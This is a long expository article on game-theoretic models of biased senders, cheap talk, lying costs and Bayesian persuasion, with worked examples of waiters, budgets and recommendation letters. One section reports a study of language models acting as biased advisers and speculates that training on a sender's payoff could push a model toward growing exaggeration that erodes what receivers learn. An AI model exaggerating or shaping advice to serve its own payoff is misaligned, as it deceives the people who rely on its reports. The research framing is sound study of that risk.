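# Misaligned information sources: why communication loses value when sender and receiver want different things

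## What a misaligned source is and how the worth of its messages is measured

A misaligned information source is an agent that has information another agent needs, but wants that agent to act differently than it would if it knew the facts. Salespeople and lobbyists are familiar examples. Economists have built formal models of such sources since the early 1980s, biologists study them in animal signals, and computer scientists now encounter them in software agents that send messages to each other and to people. The practical question in all these fields is how much a listener gains from the source's messages.

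A diner asks a waiter whether the fish is fresh. The waiter is the sender and the diner is the receiver. The state is the fact that determines the diner's best choice, in this case whether the fish is fresh or stale. The message is the waiter's answer, and the action is the diner's order. Each person has a payoff function, which gives a number for every combination of action and state. The diner gets 1 if she orders the fish when it is fresh or something else when it is stale, and 0 otherwise. The waiter earns a bonus on every portion of fish, so he gets 1 whenever she orders it, whether it is fresh or stale. They want the same order when the fish is fresh but different orders when it is stale, and that difference is the misalignment. The waiter's answer is also cheap talk, meaning that giving it does not itself change his payoff or commit him to anything, and the diner cannot check it before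 she orders.

A diner can get a wrong answer from a waiter who isn't misaligned. He may not know what came in that morning, which makes him incompetent, or the room may be so loud that she hears "fresh" when he said "not fresh", which makes the channel noisy. She couldn't tell these causes apart on a single evening, but they have different remedies. Asking again helps with noise. If she mishears each answer 30% of the time, independently, then asking three times and going with the majority raises her chance of hearing correctly from 70% to 78%. Asking again doesn't help with the incompetent waiter, who needs to check with the kitchen. Neither remedy works on the misaligned waiter, who is on a bonus, and knowing more about the fish only makes him better at choosing when to mislead. His errors also lean one way, because he will call stale fish fresh but has no reason to call fresh fish stale.

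### Bits and payoffs

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures a message by the uncertainty it removes. Entropy is the uncertainty itself. For states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

in bits. Two equally likely states have an entropy of 1 bit, and a state that is already certain has none. Mutual information is the entropy before the message minus the average entropy that remains after it. It depends only on how messages go together with states, and the receiver's wishes do not enter the formula.

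The value of communication depends on what the sender and receiver want. It is the receiver's expected payoff when she acts on the messages, minus her expected payoff when she acts without them.

Suppose fresh and stale fish are equally likely. With no message, the diner is right half the time and earns 0.5 on average. A source that is right 90% of the time in either state leaves her with a 90/10 split, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so its messages carry 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Following it earns her 0.9 on average, so its messages are worth +0.4. A source that is right only 30% of the time, perhaps a rival who wants her to choose badly, leaves her with a 30/70 split, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so its messages carry 0.12 bits. A discounting receiver, who knows how the source chooses its messages and corrects for it, does the opposite of what it suggests and is right 70% of the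 time, so the messages are worth +0.2 to her. A trusting receiver, who takes the messages at face value, is right 30% of the time, so they are worth −0.2 to her.

| Source (two equally likely states) | Bits | Value to a discounting receiver | Value to a trusting receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.53 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Right 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 30% of the time | 0.12 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
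| Always wrong | 1.00 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Calls fresh fish fresh, and stale fish fresh 60% of the time | 0.24 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The bottom row shows the waiter on a bonus when he doesn't always lie. He supplies twice as many bits as the rival who is right 30% of the time, yet a discounting diner gains the same amount from either. A trusting diner also gains from him. When he says "fresh", the fish is fresh 62.5% of the time, so ordering it is still the better choice despite his lies.

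Messages can also carry information and be worth nothing to the receiver. If the fish is fresh on 80% of evenings, a source that is right 70% of the time carries 0.08 bits per message. But even after it reports "stale", the fish is 63% likely to be fresh, so the diner orders it whatever the source reports.

*Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication* (Braghieri, 2023) gives a derivation that helps explain why the two measures diverge. In it, a receiver announces a probability for each state, and her payoff is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the state that occurs. For that decision, the value of communication to a receiver who interprets messages accurately equals the mutual information. Bits therefore measure a payoff too, but only the payoff from this particular decision, which differs from the payoff from a decision such as what to order for dinner.

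If the receiver misreads her source, the same derivation gives the information available minus the average penalty for her mistaken beliefs. Suppose a diner thinks the source that is right 30% of the time is right 90% of the time. She has 0.12 bits available and a penalty of 1.49 bits, which leaves −1.37 bits. By this measure, she ends up further from the truth than if she had heard nothing.

### How messages fail

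A message can be true but irrelevant to the decision. The waiter may tell the diner a good deal about the sauce without saying whether the fish is fresh.

A message can be too vague. A sender could say "People seem to like the fish" on a good day or a bad one. Braghieri calls a message vague if the sender uses it in more than one state, so that even a reader who understands it perfectly is left with some doubt about the state.

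A source can also mislead, by moving the receiver's belief away from the true state. This failure is the easiest to repair for a receiver who corrects for the sender's rule. If the source misleads consistently, its messages still carry information, which she can recover by inverting them, as with the rival above. But however shrewd she is, she can't learn how fresh the fish is from a speech about the sauce.

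Economists disagree about when a vague message is deceptive. Braghieri calls a message deceptive if the sender expects it to lower the probability the receiver assigns to the true state, and it does. Joel Sobel compares the message with what the sender could have said instead, so a vague answer can deceive if a precise one was available. The disagreement is about whether the sender owed the receiver a full answer. A financial adviser with a duty to her client plausibly owes one, while a celebrity who answers "no comment" to a tabloid, which is Braghieri's example, plausibly doesn't. A receiver who knows the sender's actual rule for choosing messages can be deceived under Sobel's definition but not under Braghieri's. Lying is different from deception, because a lie is a statement that is false by the conventional meaning of its words, whatever the receiver ends up believing. Expert buyers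 who expect sellers to exaggerate hear many lies and still form accurate beliefs.

### Why free information cannot hurt a lone reader

If a diner knows the waiter's rule, listening to him cannot lower her expected payoff, however hostile he is. This result goes back to the statistician David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s. After any answer from the waiter, she can still order what she would have ordered with no message, and she switches only if the answer makes another order better on average. So after each answer, she expects at least as much as her default order would give her. Averaged over all the answers, weighted by how often each occurs, her payoff is therefore at least what she would expect from always ordering the default. The value of communication is zero if the same order stays best after every answer, and positive if some answer should change it.

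A filter is any rule by which a receiver ignores, discounts, checks or weights messages, and the simplest filter is to ignore the sender. The argument requires three conditions besides the freedom to ignore him. The receiver must know the sender's rule for choosing messages, either because he fixed it in advance (commitment) or because she worked it out from his incentives. Reading the messages must take no time, effort or money. Finally, nobody else may change their behaviour because she is informed. If any of these conditions fails, the messages can harm her.

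### A wrong model of the sender

Braghieri studies a receiver who acts on her own beliefs, right or wrong, while an outside observer uses the true probabilities to calculate her expected payoff. His example is a driver outside a German car park with two gates, one under the sign *Einfahrt* (entrance) and one under *Ausfahrt* (exit). In 80% of car parks the right-hand gate is the entrance, and choosing correctly gives a payoff of 1. A driver who knows this and reads German gets 0.8 on average without the signs and 1 with them, so the signs are worth +0.2. A British driver who expects the entrance on the left gets only 0.2 without the signs. If she reads German, the signs are worth +0.8 to her, because they also correct her false expectation. If she believes that *Ausfahrt* means entrance, she picks the wrong gate every time and gets 0, so the signs are worth −0.2.

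The value in each case is what the message is worth to an accurate reader, plus the loss that the receiver's wrong prior belief would have caused without the message, minus the loss that her misreading causes. For the driver who reverses the signs, that is 0.2 + 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.2. A misaligned sender who wants to do damage tries to increase the loss from misreading.

For the case of two states and two messages, Braghieri identifies exactly which misreadings are dangerous. A receiver whose prior is roughly right but who has reversed which message points to which state never gains from listening, whatever decision she faces, and a more informative source hurts her more. The trusting diner whose source is always wrong is in this position, since each message carries a full bit of information but has the lowest value in the table.

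A receiver who underrates a source is never worse off for listening to it, provided she is right about which state each message favours, but a receiver who overrates it can be. Suppose that eating fresh fish is worth 1, eating stale fish is worth −4 and skipping the fish is worth 0, with fresh and stale equally likely. A diner should then order only if she is more than 80% sure the fish is fresh. If a source is right 70% of the time and she believes it is right 90% of the time, she orders whenever it reports "fresh" and loses 0.5 on average each time. It reports "fresh" half the time, so the value of listening is −0.25. Had she thought it was right 60% of the time, she would have skipped the fish and lost nothing. This is a decent argument for leaning towards doubt when a receiver is unsure how far to trust a source.

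A receiver who discounts an honest source too heavily loses information it could have given her. Braghieri notes that when there are more than two states, the two sides' interests may overlap enough that a deceived receiver still does better than one who heard nothing. For example, a shop assistant who exaggerates the quality of a coat may still steer a customer away from a worse one.

### A cost of attention

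If reading a message takes time or effort that the receiver values at c, the message's net value is the value of communication minus c. The source that is worth +0.2 to a discounting diner is worth −0.05 if working out what he means takes effort she values at 0.25.

A receiver who knows a message's net value beforehand can avoid a loss by not reading it. She can lose if she has to read the message to find out whether it was worth reading. Suppose she receives ten true messages, of which one is worth 0.4 to her and nine are irrelevant, and reading each one lowers her payoff by 0.05. Reading all ten lowers her payoff by 0.5, so she ends 0.1 below where she started. A sender who wants her to stay uninformed can cause this loss just by sending many messages.

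When information takes effort to transmit or process, a short, incomplete answer is weak evidence of bad faith. Braghieri observes that a sender who shares the receiver's interests might then reveal only as much as the receiver needs to choose well.

### Other agents who react

The remaining condition concerns everyone other than the receiver. When it fails, accurate information from an honest source can do harm. Hirshleifer gave the standard demonstration in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). In his model, people trade claims to corn now, corn next period if state *a* occurs, and corn next period if state *b* occurs. Everyone starts with claims to 100 units now, 200 in state *a*, and 80 in state *b*, and agrees that *a* has a probability of 0.6. With no forecast, each person's expected utility is 9.537.

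If one person receives a private and certain forecast, she sells her claims on the state that will not happen, at prices that do not yet reflect what she knows. Her expected utility rises from 9.537 to 10.210, or to 10.883 if she speculates with her whole wealth before the news gets out. If everybody receives the same forecast, prices move at once, nobody can sell the worthless claims, and each person consumes what he or she would have consumed anyway, so expected utility stays at 9.537. The private gain came entirely from other traders, so adding up what a forecast would be worth to each person who alone received it would badly overstate what it is worth to all of them together.

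Hirshleifer argues that a community of risk-averse people with different holdings would pay a knowledgeable outsider *not* to announce the state before trading begins, because the announcement adds a gamble over who ends up rich. Later economists usually explain this in terms of insurance, though his example contains no insurance contract.

Suppose one farmer harvests 100 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry one, and another farmer the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally likely, an agreement to share gives each of them 50 sacks for certain. If a forecaster announces the weather before they sign, whoever expects the good harvest has no reason to sign, so before the forecast each farmer faces an even chance of 100 sacks or nothing. If a farmer's utility is the square root of her sacks, her expected utility falls from 7.07 to 5. Blackwell's remedy of ignoring the information doesn't help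 her, because her neighbour can still use the forecast to decide whether to sign.

How widely this applies is less settled. Schlee's *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (2001) shows that better information makes everyone worse off in risk-sharing markets where the economy's total demand equals that of a single hypothetical owner of all its wealth. That is a strong condition, and Hirshleifer himself found that a public forecast has social value once people can redirect production in response to it. *The Two Faces of Information*, a more recent working paper, models both effects. In its model, public news helps people protect themselves but makes it harder for them to insure one another, and it does net harm only where market insurance is the better protection.

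Receivers' reactions also matter to an outsider who can tamper with other people's messages. *The Value of Misinformation and Disinformation* (Chang, Keblis and colleagues, 2019) models a military leader and two "followers", each of whom sees part of the leader's situation and reports it to the other over a channel that sometimes garbles the report. The paper defines disinformation as falsehood spread deliberately and misinformation as falsehood spread unknowingly, but its model treats them alike because only the error rate affects what the followers do. The model measures the value of garbling to the leader, which differs from the value of communication to the follower who reads the report.

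Chang and colleagues prove that a leader gains from garbled reports between its enemies and loses from garbled reports between its allies, provided that error rates are low and the followers respond optimally. The result holds when the followers' payoffs are identical to the leader's or exactly opposed, and for payoffs and policies close enough to those two cases. Further away from them, it can fail. In one of their examples, two groups of militants pass heavy weapons back and forth according to each other's reports of army activity. When a success for the militants is a failure for the army but the two sides weigh it differently, garbling the reports helps the army from some starting positions and hurts it from others. A plausible reason is that, unless payoffs are exactly opposed, some of an enemy's mistakes can be bad for both sides.

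The expected pattern failed in 10.1% of 500,000 randomly generated games. That figure depends on how the games were drawn, so it doesn't estimate how often a real commander would go wrong, but the exceptions are too common to dismiss as flukes. Chang and colleagues also find that garbling has no value to the leader if the followers ignore each other's reports. A leader who garbles too much may prompt them to change how they respond, for instance by moving to a channel he has not compromised.

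## A biased adviser whose words cost nothing

The diner could correct for the waiter because she knew his rule for choosing answers. A receiver usually doesn't know the rule and has to work it out from what the sender wants. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed how to do this for an adviser whose interests partly overlap with the receiver's. In their model, he tells her something true but vague, and he has to be vaguer the more his interests differ from hers.

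### Why exact honesty fails

A head of department knows how much his department can usefully spend next year. The amount is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1 million. The finance director doesn't know it, so the head sends her a message before she sets the budget. In units of £1 million, the amount needed (the state, ω) and the budget (her action, a) are both between 0 and 1. She loses (a − ω)², so she wants to grant exactly what the department needs. He loses (a − ω − b)², so he wants b more than that. If b is 0.12, he wants an extra £120,000 however much the department needs. His message is cheap talk because neither loss depends on the message itself.

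In an equilibrium, he has a rule for his messages and she has a rule for her budgets, and neither could do better by changing only their own rule. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If she grants whatever he reports, he does best by reporting ω + 0.12. If she learns to subtract 0.12, he does best by adding 0.24, and so on. Changing the code doesn't help, because whenever she can work out the exact need from his message, he can send the message that a department needing £120,000 more would have sent.

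If the head can give only vague reports, he can't exaggerate just a little. Suppose he can say only "low" or "high", and she sets one budget for each answer. Saying "high" instead of "low" then raises the budget by a large step, so a head whose need is small would get far more than he wants.

### How wide the intervals have to be

In equilibrium he reports only which interval the need lies in. Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the boundaries between intervals, and a₁, a₂ and so on the budgets she grants. A head whose need is exactly at a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side of it, or heads close to the boundary would switch. He wants tⱼ + b, so the two budgets must be equally far from that amount:

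tⱼ + b = (aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁)/2.

Her best budget after each message is the midpoint of the interval. Substituting the midpoints and rearranging gives

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, they fill the scale when Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N(N − 1) must be less than 1/(2b). The largest N that satisfies this is

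N = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

Two intervals are possible only if b is below 1/4. At 1/4 or above, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the messages are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them. A head who wants £250,000 more than the director would want to give can't tell her anything she should believe, even though both agree that a department with greater needs should get more.

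Babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias, because a sender whose messages are ignored has no reason to make them informative. There is one equilibrium for each number of intervals up to the maximum. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the state, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. Their proof that interval equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected without changing the theorem.

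### What vagueness costs both sides

At b = 0.12 the formula gives two intervals, a lower one of length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and an upper one of length 0.74. The head in effect says "under £260,000" or "over £260,000", and the director grants £130,000 or £630,000. A head who needs exactly £260,000 would like £380,000, which is halfway between the two budgets.

His message carries 0.83 bits. The director's expected squared loss within an interval of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, so her overall expected loss is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 = 0.035. With no message, she would grant £500,000 every time, and her expected loss would be 0.083. The value of communication is the difference, 0.048.

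The head loses more than she does. Her budgets are right on average, so they fall short of his wishes by b on average, and he also suffers from her errors. His expected loss is 0.0352 + 0.12² = 0.0496. If he could report the exact need and have her believe it, he would lose only 0.0144. His bias gets him no extra money on average, and it makes her trust him too little to set the right budget. He would gladly commit to honesty before learning the need, but once he knew it he would want to break his word.

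*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on language models, calculates the most informative equilibrium for four biases. The table also includes the threshold at 0.25.

| Bias b | Intervals | Boundaries | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss | Sender's loss if he could prove the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
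| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

The messages are most precise at the bottom of the scale. At b = 0.04, the lowest message covers a range of £10,000 and the highest a range of £490,000. A head who wants more money has little reason to understate his need, so the director can take an admission of small need almost literally, but she can infer only roughly how much he needs from a claim of great need.

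### People tell more than they should

Economists have tested the model in laboratories for decades. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) used a simple version with five possible states and five matching messages, and varied how far the two players' preferences diverged. Senders conveyed less information as the divergence grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, and average payoffs were very close to those of the most informative equilibrium. But senders' messages revealed more about the state than they would in that equilibrium, and receivers relied on them more, a pattern economists call over-communication. The players probably gained so little from it because receivers who rely too much on exaggerated messages lose much of the benefit of the extra information.

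Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, recruited 74 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, to play 30 rounds each. In every round, a sender saw a whole number between −100 and 100 and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose a number from the same range. Receivers earned more the closer their choice was to the true number. Senders earned more the closer that choice was to the true number plus 80 in the first 15 rounds, and plus 40 in the last 15. On a scale 200 wide, those are biases of 0.4 and 0.2. Babbling is therefore the only equilibrium in the early rounds, while the later rounds also allow one in which the sender reveals only whether the number is above or below −80.

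Some senders could only pick a number on a slider, while others could type whatever they liked. The correlation between the true number and the receiver's choice was 0.47 with the slider and 0.64 with free text. It would have been about 0.37 if everyone had played the most informative equilibrium. Accuracy improved more modestly, with receivers missing the true number by 43.6 on average with the slider and 39.0 with text, compared with about 46 in equilibrium. Minozzi and Woon had expected free text to reduce over-communication, because it is easier to be vague in words than on a slider, but found the opposite. Senders gained more from free text than receivers did, mainly in the rounds with the larger bias.

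Minozzi and Woon, summing up 25 years of such experiments, write that senders add something to the true number rather than dividing the scale into intervals. One explanation is that people start from honesty and reason only a step or two ahead. A sender who expects the receiver to believe him adds b, and one who expects her to subtract b adds 2b, but few people continue this reasoning to equilibrium. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found over-communication among Taiwanese subjects and used this kind of limited reasoning to classify them.

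### Language models in the adviser's seat

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender. Four were standard models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) and four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). In each prompt, the researchers gave the model the state, the bias and the sender's payoff rule, and asked for one short message. They used 200 states at each of five biases, including zero, and collected 39,569 responses across all versions of the experiment. They left Llama out of the pooled results because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format.

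To measure the information in the messages, they divided the scale into 20 equal bins and calculated the mutual information as a share of the 4.32 bits needed to identify the right bin. Full honesty scores 1 and babbling scores 0. As the bias b rises from 0.01 to 0.12, the equilibrium score falls from 0.53 to 0.18, but the models' average score fell only from 0.96 to 0.82.

The models reported the state plus the bias, as human senders tend to do, but more consistently. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. Taken literally, such a report is a lie, but a reader who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the state.

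Suppose the finance director gets her advice from such a model at b = 0.12. If she grants what it reports, she overspends by £120,000 each time and loses 0.12² = 0.0144. That is less than half of the 0.0352 she would lose in equilibrium, where she and her adviser are both fully strategic. If she subtracts 0.12 first, she loses nothing. The models followed the rule closely but not perfectly. The median sender's loss at this bias was 0.0163, which implies that a receiver who corrected for the offset would have lost only about 0.002.

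The messages were about equally informative whether the prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff or told it that accurate and honest communication was important.

Some models did much better with a hint. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four standard models almost never did. The reasoning models may have recalled the formula instead of deriving the answer, since it is well known and was very likely in their training data. The researchers therefore also gave the models a number of intervals that was too high for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated the true intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages, while every other model did so in 2% or less.

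Hasani Balyani and colleagues nearly published the wrong result because their planned analysis used a single linear formula to convert the first number in each message into an action. That works for plain numbers, but after the hint some messages read "Interval 7" and others gave a range such as 0.51 to 0.74, so the formula treated interval labels and endpoints as points on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the seven equilibrium intervals correctly in 80% of its messages, but the analysis recorded only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. The corrected score was 0.54. The researchers found the mistake by checking the wording of the messages directly. A real receiver who can't interpret the format of an informative message may likewise conclude that the sender is babbling.

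### Would training end the transparency?

The experiment gave the models no reason to be vague. The simulated receiver learned each model's rule from its messages and then corrected for it. Against this receiver, a sender with bias b = 0.12 loses 0.0144 by reporting exactly and 0.0496 by reporting the equilibrium intervals. The hint raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

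If a company trained a model to maximise the sender's payoff, the result would depend on the receivers used in training. If they trusted every report, training would leave the model as it is, because reporting ω + b already produces the action that maximises the sender's payoff. If they instead corrected at once for any change in the model's reporting rule, exaggerating more would not raise that payoff.

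The danger comes from receivers who correct slowly. A model that adds 0.24 while receivers still subtract 0.12 fully achieves its objective until they catch up, and then it has an incentive to add 0.36. The reports stay informative while they have room to rise. But if they can't go above 1, more of the high states produce the same report as the offset grows. With an offset of 0.75, even a director who knew the offset would lose 0.75³/12 = 0.035, the same as in equilibrium, and with an offset of 1 every report would be identical.

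Some evidence suggests that exaggeration grows with experience. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two human senders with privately known biases advised the same receiver, and they exaggerated more over time until communication broke down. Unlike in this game, the receiver didn't know the biases. Condorelli and Furlan, whose simulations Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite, trained software senders inside the Crawford-Sobel game and found that communication tended to be less informative when bias was larger. The eight models were therefore probably transparent because nobody trained them on this payoff, and it would be unwise to count on the same transparency in a system optimised for sales.

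### When lying costs a little

Lying is rarely free. Auditors may check a department's request, or the head may dislike writing down a false number. Suppose he pays k times the square of his exaggeration, and suppose for the moment that the department's need has no upper or lower limit. If the director subtracts d from every report, a head who reports r loses

(r − d − ω − b)² + k(r − ω)².

His best report satisfies (r − d − ω − b) + k(r − ω) = 0. In equilibrium, her correction d must equal his exaggeration, so r = ω + d, which gives d = b/k. He always exaggerates by b/k, and she subtracts that amount to learn the exact need. He doesn't exaggerate further because the extra penalty would outweigh the extra money.

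With b = 0.12 and k = 0.5, the sender exaggerates by 0.24 and incurs a penalty of 0.029. With k = 0.01, he exaggerates by 12 and incurs a penalty of 1.44. The director is fully informed in both cases, but lowering k increases both the exaggeration and the sender's total penalty. At k = 0, no correction satisfies the condition, and the sender can again convey only which interval the true value lies in.

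Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, finds the same jump at zero in a model where the sender's cost depends on a reference point the receiver can't see, such as an analyst's own valuation model. As the cost shrinks, the sender stretches his reports over such a wide range that errors in the reference point hardly matter. The stretching can leave him worse off than babbling would, in which case he would probably refuse to take part if he could. In the budget example, with needs again between 0 and 1 but no ceiling on reports, the head's expected loss approaches 0.134 as k shrinks, compared with 0.098 under babbling.

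Some models have less hopeful results. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003), the sender has both free and costly messages, and the outcome approaches ordinary cheap talk as the cost of misreporting falls. Kartik's later paper, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, has equilibria in which senders in low states reveal their state and those in high states all send the same top messages. The ceiling on reports matters a great deal here, because a seller who already has five stars out of five can't exaggerate further to stand out, whereas an analyst can always raise a price target.

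The effect of a penalty also depends on what it punishes. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) compares a penalty for lying, which is departing from the literal meaning of a report, with a penalty for deception, which is leaving the receiver with a false belief. In the model, the available language describes the state imperfectly. A heavier penalty for lying reduces exaggeration, but it also makes reports less informative, because the sender passes on the flaws of the language. A heavier penalty for deception makes reports more informative and more exaggerated. The most efficient way to get nearly full information in the model is to punish deception heavily and tolerate some lying. This policy is harder to enforce, because a court can more easily compare a statement with a standard than establish what someone believed.

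### When disagreement is rare

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the two sides disagree in every state. Eliaz and Frug (2022), in *Toxic Types and Infectious Communication Breakdown*, ask what happens if they disagree in only a few states. A job applicant knows his ability θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and tells an employer about it. Both want the employer to give him a task a that matches his ability, and each gets a payoff of θ minus a loss that grows with the mismatch. But the employer would rather not hire anyone whose ability is below 0.1, while every applicant wants the job. Eliaz and Frug call the applicants she would turn away "toxic types".

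These applicants can't reveal their true ability, so they send the same message as some more able ones. The employer will hire applicants who send the lowest message only if they are worth at least 0.1 on average. Their abilities must therefore range from 0 to some x above 0.2, and she gives them all the task x/2.

An applicant just below x then gets a task much too easy for him. If applicants just above x could state their exact ability, he would pretend to be one of them. To prevent this, the next message must lead to the task 3x/2, which is as far above x as x/2 is below it. This is the midpoint of the interval from x to 2x. The same argument applies at 2x and at every boundary above it, so all the intervals have equal length. This is the 4b rule with b equal to zero, except that the toxic types force the lowest interval to be wide. Each interval must be longer than 0.2, so there can be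 at most four.

An applicant with an ability of 0.9 therefore cannot tell the employer his exact level, although both know from his message that they agree on the best task for him. Eliaz and Frug prove that the number of intervals stays finite however rare the toxic types are. The loss can still be small. With a squared loss and four intervals, mismatched tasks cause an average loss of 0.005, and if the threshold were 0.01 instead of 0.1, there could be 49 intervals.

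The spread to all states also depends on both sides weighing errors equally in either direction. In one of Eliaz and Frug's examples, the employer's loss from a task that is too easy is four times her loss from one that is too hard by the same amount. She then sets harder tasks within each interval, and each interval is half as long as the one below it: 0 to ¼, ¼ to ⅜, and so on towards ½. Every applicant above ½ can state his ability exactly.

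Checking up on the applicant later can make his first message less informative. Eliaz and Frug add a second period. Before it begins, the employer sees a signal that is usually exact but sometimes pure noise, and she can then change the task or dismiss him. However rare the toxic types are, the applicant's message can then distinguish at most two intervals. In some cases, both he and the employer would be better off if she couldn't check.

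## A recommender that fixes its policy in advance

The head of department would have gained from binding himself to honesty before he learned how much he needed. But a sender who can bind himself doesn't always choose honesty. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied a sender who fixes his rule for choosing messages before he learns the state, shows it to the receiver and then has to follow it. They found that he does at least as well as he would under any other form of communication, including cheap talk, but that the receiver may gain nothing.

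Their example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must report whatever it finds. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With the prosecutor's best design, she convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows exactly what he is trying to do. Dughmi's *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* recasts this story as one about a recommendation letter.

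### The professor's best letter

One student in three is strong. A recruiter gains 1 from hiring a strong student, loses 1 from hiring a weak one and gets 0 if she hires nobody. The professor knows which students are strong, and he gets 1 whenever she hires one of his students, strong or weak.

Without a letter, hiring a student would earn her 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, so she hires nobody. If the professor recommended only the strong students, she would hire them, and each side would earn 1/3 per student. He can do better by adding some weak ones. Let p₁ be the share of strong students he recommends and p₂ the share of weak students. If she hires everyone he recommends, she earns

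p₁/3 − 2p₂/3

per student. She will follow his advice only if this is at least zero, so p₂ can be at most half of p₁. This requirement is the obedience condition, which *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains with the same letter for researchers who train learning agents. The professor earns p₁/3 + 2p₂/3, which rises with both shares, so he recommends every strong student and half of the weak ones. She hires two thirds of all the students, and he earns 2/3, twice as much as from an honest letter.

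Before reading the letter, the recruiter faces 0.92 bits of uncertainty. A recommended student is equally likely to be strong or weak, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, while a student without a recommendation is certainly weak. The recommender recommends two thirds of the students, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.67 bits, and the letter carries 0.92 − 0.67 = 0.25 bits. Its value to the recruiter is zero, because her gains from the strong students she hires equal her losses from the weak ones. An honest letter would carry 0.92 bits and be worth 1/3 to her.

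| Share of weak students recommended | Bits | Value to a discounting recruiter | Value to a trusting recruiter | Professor's payoff from a discounting recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3/4 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 |
| all | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |

The professor stops at exactly one half, where the obedience condition holds with equality. If the recruiter strictly preferred to hire the students he recommends, he could recommend a few more weak ones and she would still hire them all. He also recommends every strong student, since each one makes his letter more convincing and gets him another hire.

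Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best policy from a graph of the professor's payoff against the recruiter's belief that a student is strong. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and 1 for beliefs of 1/2 or more. A policy can spread the recruiter's belief over any values that average to her original 1/3. The professor can therefore draw a straight line between two points of the graph, on either side of 1/3, and get an average payoff equal to the line's height at 1/3. The best line runs from a belief of 0 and a payoff of 0 to a belief of 1/2 and a payoff of 1, which gives her an average payoff of 2/3.

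Bringing the professor's and recruiter's interests closer can make the letter less informative. If the recruiter lost 2 instead of 1 from a weak hire, the professor could recommend only a quarter of the weak students, and his letter would carry 0.46 bits. If she lost only 0.5, he could recommend everyone, and his letter would carry no information. The letter is worth zero to her in both cases.

Some committed senders choose full honesty. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician who wants the socially best policy, ω. The lobbyist wants αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is an extreme policy. He commissions a study that reveals everything if α is above 1/2, and no study if it is below 1/2. His choice doesn't depend on how extreme ω\* is, because his loss from that part of the disagreement is the same whatever he reveals. For the same reason, the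 head of department would commit to exact reports at any bias b. The amount he wants rises one for one with the need, so vague reports would only add errors to a shortfall he can't avoid.

### Two programs learn the letter

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, tested whether learning programs find such policies by trial and error. In their general model the sender commits to a single number p. With probability p it recommends the action that is best for the receiver, and otherwise it recommends the action that is best for itself. Let V_RR be the receiver's expected reward from always following the first kind of advice, V_RS its reward from always following the second kind, and U₀ its reward from acting alone. The obedience condition is then

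pV_RR + (1 − p)V_RS ≥ U₀,

and the smallest share of receiver-optimal advice that satisfies it is

p_min = (U₀ − V_RS)/(V_RR − V_RS).

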